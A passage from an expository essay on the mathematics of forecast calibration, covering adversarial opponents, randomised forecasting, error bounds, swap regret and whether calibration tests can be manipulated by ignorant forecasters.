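or about 0.41, however many days there are. By a standard theorem, such a sum settles down to a finite limit with probability 1, and this can only happen if the average error tends to zero.

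Every probability in this argument is the forecaster's own, so the theorem describes only the forecaster's beliefs, not the weather. In a published comment, Joseph Kadane gave the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on even-numbered ones. This person is coherent and certain of being calibrated, but will probably be wrong within a few days.

Dawid found this certainty troubling. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day and gives the next day's maximum a 50% chance of exceeding it. To a coherent forecaster, the results are like tosses of a fair coin. If the maximum exceeds the named temperature on 800 of the first 1,000 days, the forecaster must treat this as an extraordinary coincidence and still give the next maximum a 50% chance of exceeding the named temperature. Changing that probability would be incoherent, because the forecaster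 already took the record into account when choosing the temperature. Dawid concluded that people should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as those of a computer program and change them if the forecasts keep failing, even if doing so is incoherent. Kadane replied that the theorem concerns the infinitely distant future, so no finite run of bad forecasts can contradict it. That is true, but it gives the forecaster no reason to trust the next forecast after 1,000 bad ones.

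### An opponent who defeats every fixed rule

Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened, and Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can be. In his proof, when the forecast x is at most 1/2, it rains with probability x + 1/2, and when x is higher, it rains with probability 1 − x. It therefore rains on about 80% of the days with a forecast of 0.3 and 10% of the days with a forecast of 0.9. The probability of rain never equals the forecast.

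Dawid replied the same year with an even simpler opponent, who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. The frequency of rain is then 1 on every level set with a forecast below 0.5 and 0 on the others. The gap between forecast and frequency is therefore at least 0.5 on every level set, and so is the ECE, which is the average of these gaps. This works against any fixed rule because the opponent can compute the next forecast from the rule and the past weather.

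Suppose a forecaster models the weather as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely. After r wet days out of n, the forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2). The first forecast is 1/2, so the opponent makes that day dry. The next forecast is 1/3, so the opponent makes the second day wet, and the forecast returns to 1/2. Dry and wet days then alternate forever, with a forecast of 0.5 before each dry day and slightly less before each wet one. By Dawid's theorem, the forecaster is certain of passing a calibration test on the days with forecasts of at least 0.5, but all of those days are dry. A more sophisticated rule would detect the alternation, but the opponent would then choose a different sequence.

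In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot (2013) proves that every fixed rule fails on "typical" sequences, even if we only compare average forecasts and outcomes on days with forecasts above one half and on days with forecasts below it. He sees this as a problem for the view that rational people must be coherent, since it would require them to be certain of succeeding at a task they typically fail. But "typical" is a term from topology here and doesn't mean "probable", so the theorem doesn't establish how likely a forecaster is to fail. If the weather is a series of fair coin tosses, someone who always says 0.5 will be calibrated with probability 1, although this rule also fails on typical sequences.

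### Randomised forecasts

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster can prevent an opponent from forcing miscalibration by choosing forecasts at random. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but must decide whether it rains before the forecaster draws that day's forecast. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51, for example, the opponent can't arrange for rain to follow only the lower forecast.

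Belot notes that randomising doesn't help against an opponent who chooses the outcome after seeing the forecast. So the guarantee doesn't extend to forecasts that change the outcome, such as risk estimates that lead doctors to treat a patient.

To see why randomising is enough, suppose the forecaster makes predictions for T days using only the values 0, 1/m, 2/m, ..., 1. We measure the total error, which is T times the ECE.

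1. Imagine that the opponent had to reveal their method first. The forecaster would then know the probability of rain each day and could round it to the nearest allowed value. Rounding adds an error of at most 1/(2m) per day, or T/(2m) in total.
2. Luck adds some error too. If the forecaster uses a value n times, the number of wet days will typically differ from the expected number by up to √n/2. Over all m + 1 values, this adds at most √((m + 1)T)/2 on average.
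3. The minimax theorem of game theory says that in a game like this, with finitely many strategies, it doesn't matter which side has to reveal its randomised method first. Some randomised forecasting method must therefore achieve the same total against every opponent.

Here are the bounds for a million days.

| Value of m | Rounding | Luck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 1,700 | 51,700 |
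| 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 15,800 | 16,300 |

The best m is roughly T^(1/3), which makes the total error about T^(2/3). With m = 100, the ECE is about 0.01, so the forecasts are off by one percentage point on average. Reducing the ECE tenfold would take about 1,000 times as many days.

The minimax theorem shows that a suitable method exists but doesn't provide one. With just ten days and eleven possible forecasts, there are 11^1023 rules to randomise over. A more practical approach balances the errors from day to day. In *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, Zhang (2026) traces this approach to a 1999 paper by Foster.

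For example, suppose the forecaster says 0.45 for the range from 0.4 to 0.5, and 0.55 for the range from 0.5 to 0.6. It has rained on 56 of the 100 days with a forecast of 0.45, 6 more than the top of that range allows. It has rained on 47 of the 100 days with a forecast of 0.55, 3 fewer than the bottom of that range allows. The forecaster now says 0.45 with probability 1/3 and 0.55 with probability 2/3, so the forecast with the larger error is less likely. The table shows how the sum of squared errors changes.

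| | Forecast of 0.45 (probability 1/3) | Forecast of 0.55 (probability 2/3) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 6 becomes 6.5, so +6.25 | 3 becomes 2.5, so −2.75 | +0.25 |
| Dry | 6 becomes 5.5, so −5.75 | 3 becomes 3.5, so +3.25 | +0.25 |

The average change is the same in both rows, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing one over the other. The lowest range can't have too few wet days and the highest can't have too many, so the forecaster can always find a pair of neighbouring ranges like this, unless some range has no error, in which case the forecaster announces that one. The sum of the squared errors grows by at most 1 per day on average, so the errors add up to at most √(mT). The width of the ranges adds another T/(2m). For a million days and 100 ranges, the bound is 15,000. The forecaster can do this without knowing any meteorology, by counting the wet days that followed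 each forecast.

### How fast the total error must grow

For more than 20 years, nobody could improve on the T^(2/3) bound. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, proved that a slightly smaller exponent is possible but didn't calculate it. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, obtained an exponent of 0.662942288.

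Fair coin tosses force a total error of at least about √T on any forecaster. In 2021 Qiao and Valiant found an opponent who forces at least T^0.528. Dagan and colleagues raised this to T^0.54389 with an opponent who draws the whole sequence of weather in advance, and so doesn't react to the forecasts. The table ignores constant factors.

| Bound on the total error | Exponent of T | For a million days |
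|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's guarantee, 1998 | 0.667 | 10,000 |
| Forecaster's guarantee, 2026 | 0.663 | 9,500 |
| Forced by the opponent, 2024 | 0.544 | 1,800 |
| Forced by fair coin tosses | 0.5 | 1,000 |

The improved guarantees come from a game on a row of n cells. In each round, one player points to an empty cell. The other player may erase any minus signs to the left of that cell and any plus signs to its right, and must then put a plus or minus sign in that cell. The first player tries to maximize the number of signs left at the end, and the second tries to minimize it.

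Each cell represents a range of forecasts, and a sign in a cell represents the error that has built up there. A plus means that it has rained more often than forecast. Suppose there is a plus at 0.6, and the forecaster knows that today's probability of rain is 0.5 (as in the first step of the minimax argument). Forecasting 0.6 today reduces that error on average. This is why plus signs above today's probability and minus signs below it can be erased in the game.

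Dagan and colleagues prove that the second player can limit the number of remaining signs to about n^(1−ε) for some positive ε, and that this reduces the exponent for calibration to 2/3 − ε/18. Dai and Fishelson find a simpler strategy for the second player and a less wasteful way to turn it into forecasts.

These gains are mainly of theoretical interest. The new exponent lowers the bound for a million days by only about 5%, and the proof again relies on the minimax theorem. In July 2026, Zhang turned the strategy by Dagan and colleagues into a polynomial-time algorithm, but its running time grows as T^(7/2) · log T, so forecasting for a million days would take about 2 × 10²² steps, ignoring constants.

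### Smooth calibration error

The smooth calibration error treats similar forecasts alike, so it stays tiny when the opponent alternates dry and wet days as above. A forecaster who only has to keep this error small doesn't need to randomise. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, cite a fixed rule whose forecasts over T days are always within a total distance of 2√T + 1 of calibrated forecasts. Over a million days, this averages about 0.002 per day.

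Fair coin tosses don't show that √T is the best possible rate for the smooth error. After too many wet days, the forecaster can say 0.51 instead of 0.50 for a while, and the new errors cancel the old ones because the smooth error barely distinguishes between the two forecasts. The best known lower bound was T^(1/3) until November 2026, when Ji and Gu raised it to √T, which matches the guarantee up to a constant factor. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, developed some of the ideas in the proof under their guidance.

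Their opponent keeps track of S, the number of wet days so far minus the sum of the forecasts. Let r be √T/3, or about 333 for a million days. As long as S stays between −r and r, it rains with probability

q = 1/2 + S/(4r).

If S reaches r, it rains every day from then on, and if S reaches −r, it stays dry. Forecasts lie between 0 and 1, so S can't move back towards zero after that, and the total error is at least r.

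To prevent this, the forecaster has to keep moving S back towards zero. When S is 100, the probability of rain is 0.575, so the forecast has to be higher, such as 0.6. When S is −100, the probability is 0.425, so the forecast has to be lower. These forecasts are further from 0.5 than the probabilities are, and a gambler can exploit this by selling tickets when the forecast is above 0.5 and buying them when it is below.

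If the forecast is p, let the gambler buy 1/2 − p tickets. This number changes no faster than the forecast, so the smooth calibration error is at least as large as the gambler's expected profit, which on each day is

(1/2 − p)(q − p) = (q − p)² − (S/(4r)) · (q − p).

On the same day, S² grows on average by

q(1 − q) + (q − p)² + 2S(q − p).

If we divide the second expression by 8r and add it to the first, the terms with S cancel, leaving at least q(1 − q)/(8r) whatever the forecaster does. Since q stays between 1/4 and 3/4, this adds up to at least about 70 over a million days. As long as S stays below 333, S²/(8r) accounts for at most about 42 of this, so the gambler makes at least 28. The forecaster can therefore avoid a large S only by losing money to the gambler. With a more careful calculation, Ji and Gu show that the expected smooth calibration error is at least (9/155)√T, or 58 for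 a million days.

### Calibrated forecasts in games

A user's swap regret is at most twice the ECE if utilities lie between 0 and 1. A user who best responds to the randomised forecasts for a million days therefore has expected swap regret of no more than about 0.02 per day, and less over longer periods. This holds for all users at once, even if the opponent knows their utilities.

With a forecasting method that guarantees calibration, Foster and Vohra's 1997 theorem about games no longer has to assume that calibrated forecasts are available. If both players use such a method to forecast each other's moves, and best respond to the forecasts, the frequencies of their joint moves approach the set of correlated equilibria. Neither player has to know the other's payoffs, and no mediator has to recommend moves.

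Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing every day. A driver gains 1 by going while the other waits, gets 0 by waiting, and loses 10 if both go and crash. If they take turns, each can correctly forecast the other's move, and neither can gain by swapping "go" and "wait". They behave as if they were following a traffic light. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they will reach, and it could be one in which the same driver always waits.

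Roth and Shi mention the related result that players who respond gradually to smoothly calibrated forecasts approach a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently and none can gain by changing strategy alone.

### Protecting users at faster rates

A single decision maker running their own learning algorithm can keep their total swap regret to about √T. A forecaster can't match this by keeping the ECE low, because an opponent can force a total ECE of T^0.54389, which grows faster than √T. Several papers therefore replace low ECE with a weaker requirement that still protects every user.

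*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) replaces swap regret with external regret, which is measured against the best fixed action. It defines U-calibration error as the largest external regret that the forecasts produce under any bounded proper scoring rule. The paper proves that every user's average external regret vanishes if and only if the average U-calibration error does, and it gives a method that keeps the total error to about √T. Minimising the Brier score alone would not be enough, because some users could still have high regret. Forecasts can have no U-calibration error and still be miscalibrated, like the earlier forecasts of 1/4 before every dry day and 3/4 before every wet one.

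Roth and Shi showed that forecasters can achieve the √T rate for swap regret, up to logarithmic factors. When the outcome is rain or no rain, their forecaster aims to be right on average over every interval of forecasts rather than at every value. If the forecast falls in an interval on n days, the total error over those days grows only as about √n. The resulting bound on a user's swap regret grows with the number of actions, as it does with the cutoff calibration error.

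The difference is larger when the forecast consists of several numbers. According to Roth and Shi, the best known rate for calibration at the time was T^(2d/(2d+1)) for d numbers. For ten numbers and a million rounds, this allows an average error of about 0.5, which is too large to be useful. Their method has a rate of about T^(2/3) in any dimension, but it requires users to respond gradually and the forecaster to know the maximum number of actions. Its running time also grows exponentially with d.

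Hu and Wu gave a method for yes-or-no outcomes whose regret bound does not depend on the number of actions. It keeps the expected CDL, the largest swap regret of any user, to about log T/√T per day. No method can guarantee that the ECE shrinks this fast. The ECE can be much larger than the CDL when a forecaster uses many values. For example, if a forecaster uses 1,000 evenly spaced values equally often and each is wrong by about 0.03, the ECE is about 0.03 but the CDL is at most about 0.002.

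| What the forecaster controls | Total over T days, ignoring constants | What users can't improve on by much |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | T^0.663 | Any rule based on the forecast |
| CDL | √T · log T | Any rule based on the forecast |
| Errors over intervals | √(T · log T) · number of actions | Swapping one action for another |
| U-calibration error | √T | Taking one fixed action |

A faster rate doesn't always mean a smaller error in practice. For a million days, √T · log T is about 14,000, while T^0.663 is about 9,500. If the constants were equal, the CDL bound of √T · log T would become the smaller one only after tens of millions of rounds. A website that predicts clicks might reach that many rounds, but a daily weather forecaster won't.

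*Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (Hu, Schneider and Wu, 2026) extends the √T · log T rate to tasks in which the action is a number between 0 and 1 and the loss is convex and not too steep. One result is the first method for forecasting medians that reaches this rate without extra assumptions. A fine grid reduces rounding errors and a coarse one reduces errors due to chance, but no single grid does both well enough. The paper's method therefore uses several grids at once and chooses between them according to how uncertain the outcome is.

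### Can an ignorant forecaster pass?

The randomised method works for someone who knows nothing about the weather. In their 2011 survey *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra therefore conclude that a calibration test can't distinguish this person from an expert.

A stricter test could also check the forecasts on selected days. Suppose two dry days and two wet days alternate forever, and the forecast is always 0.5. This forecast passes on all days, on the odd-numbered days and on the even-numbered days. It fails on the days that follow two dry days, because those days are always wet. But Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, proved that a forecaster who knows the tests in advance can pass an infinite list of them, including every test a computer could run.

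Foster and Vohra describe a more general result by Alvaro Sandroni. If a test gives its verdict after a finite number of days and passes anyone who knows the true probabilities at least 95% of the time, then a forecaster who doesn't know them can also pass at least 95% of the time, whatever the weather does. The proof again uses the minimax theorem. If the opponent had to reveal their method first, the forecaster would know the true probabilities and could pass at least 95% of the time. The theorem then implies that some randomised method does as well without knowing them.

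Several methods make cheating harder. Fortnow and Vohra designed a test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which ordinary computers are thought to be unable to do efficiently. Feinberg and Stewart compare several forecasters and check that each is calibrated on the days when another makes a particular forecast. If one of them knows the true probabilities, this check exposes the others. Judging experts by the Brier score, as Foster and Hart recommend, also helps because it rewards resolution.

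Calibration guarantees low swap regret to a user who trusts the forecasts, even if the forecaster is ignorant. Low swap regret implies low external regret, so the user does almost as well as someone who knew the base rate from the start. The user may do no better than that, though, because a constant forecast of the base rate is also calibrated.

An ignorant forecaster also needs to see the outcomes regularly, because the method works by correcting earlier errors. People who forecast distant events don't get this regular feedback. Foster and Vohra quote figures from Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic pundits, who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. The optimists gave a 65% probability to good outcomes that happened only 15% of the time, and the pessimists gave 70% to bad outcomes that happened only 12% of the time. This poor calibration was a good reason not to treat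 the pundits' numbers as probabilities, although good calibration would not have proved that they were experts.
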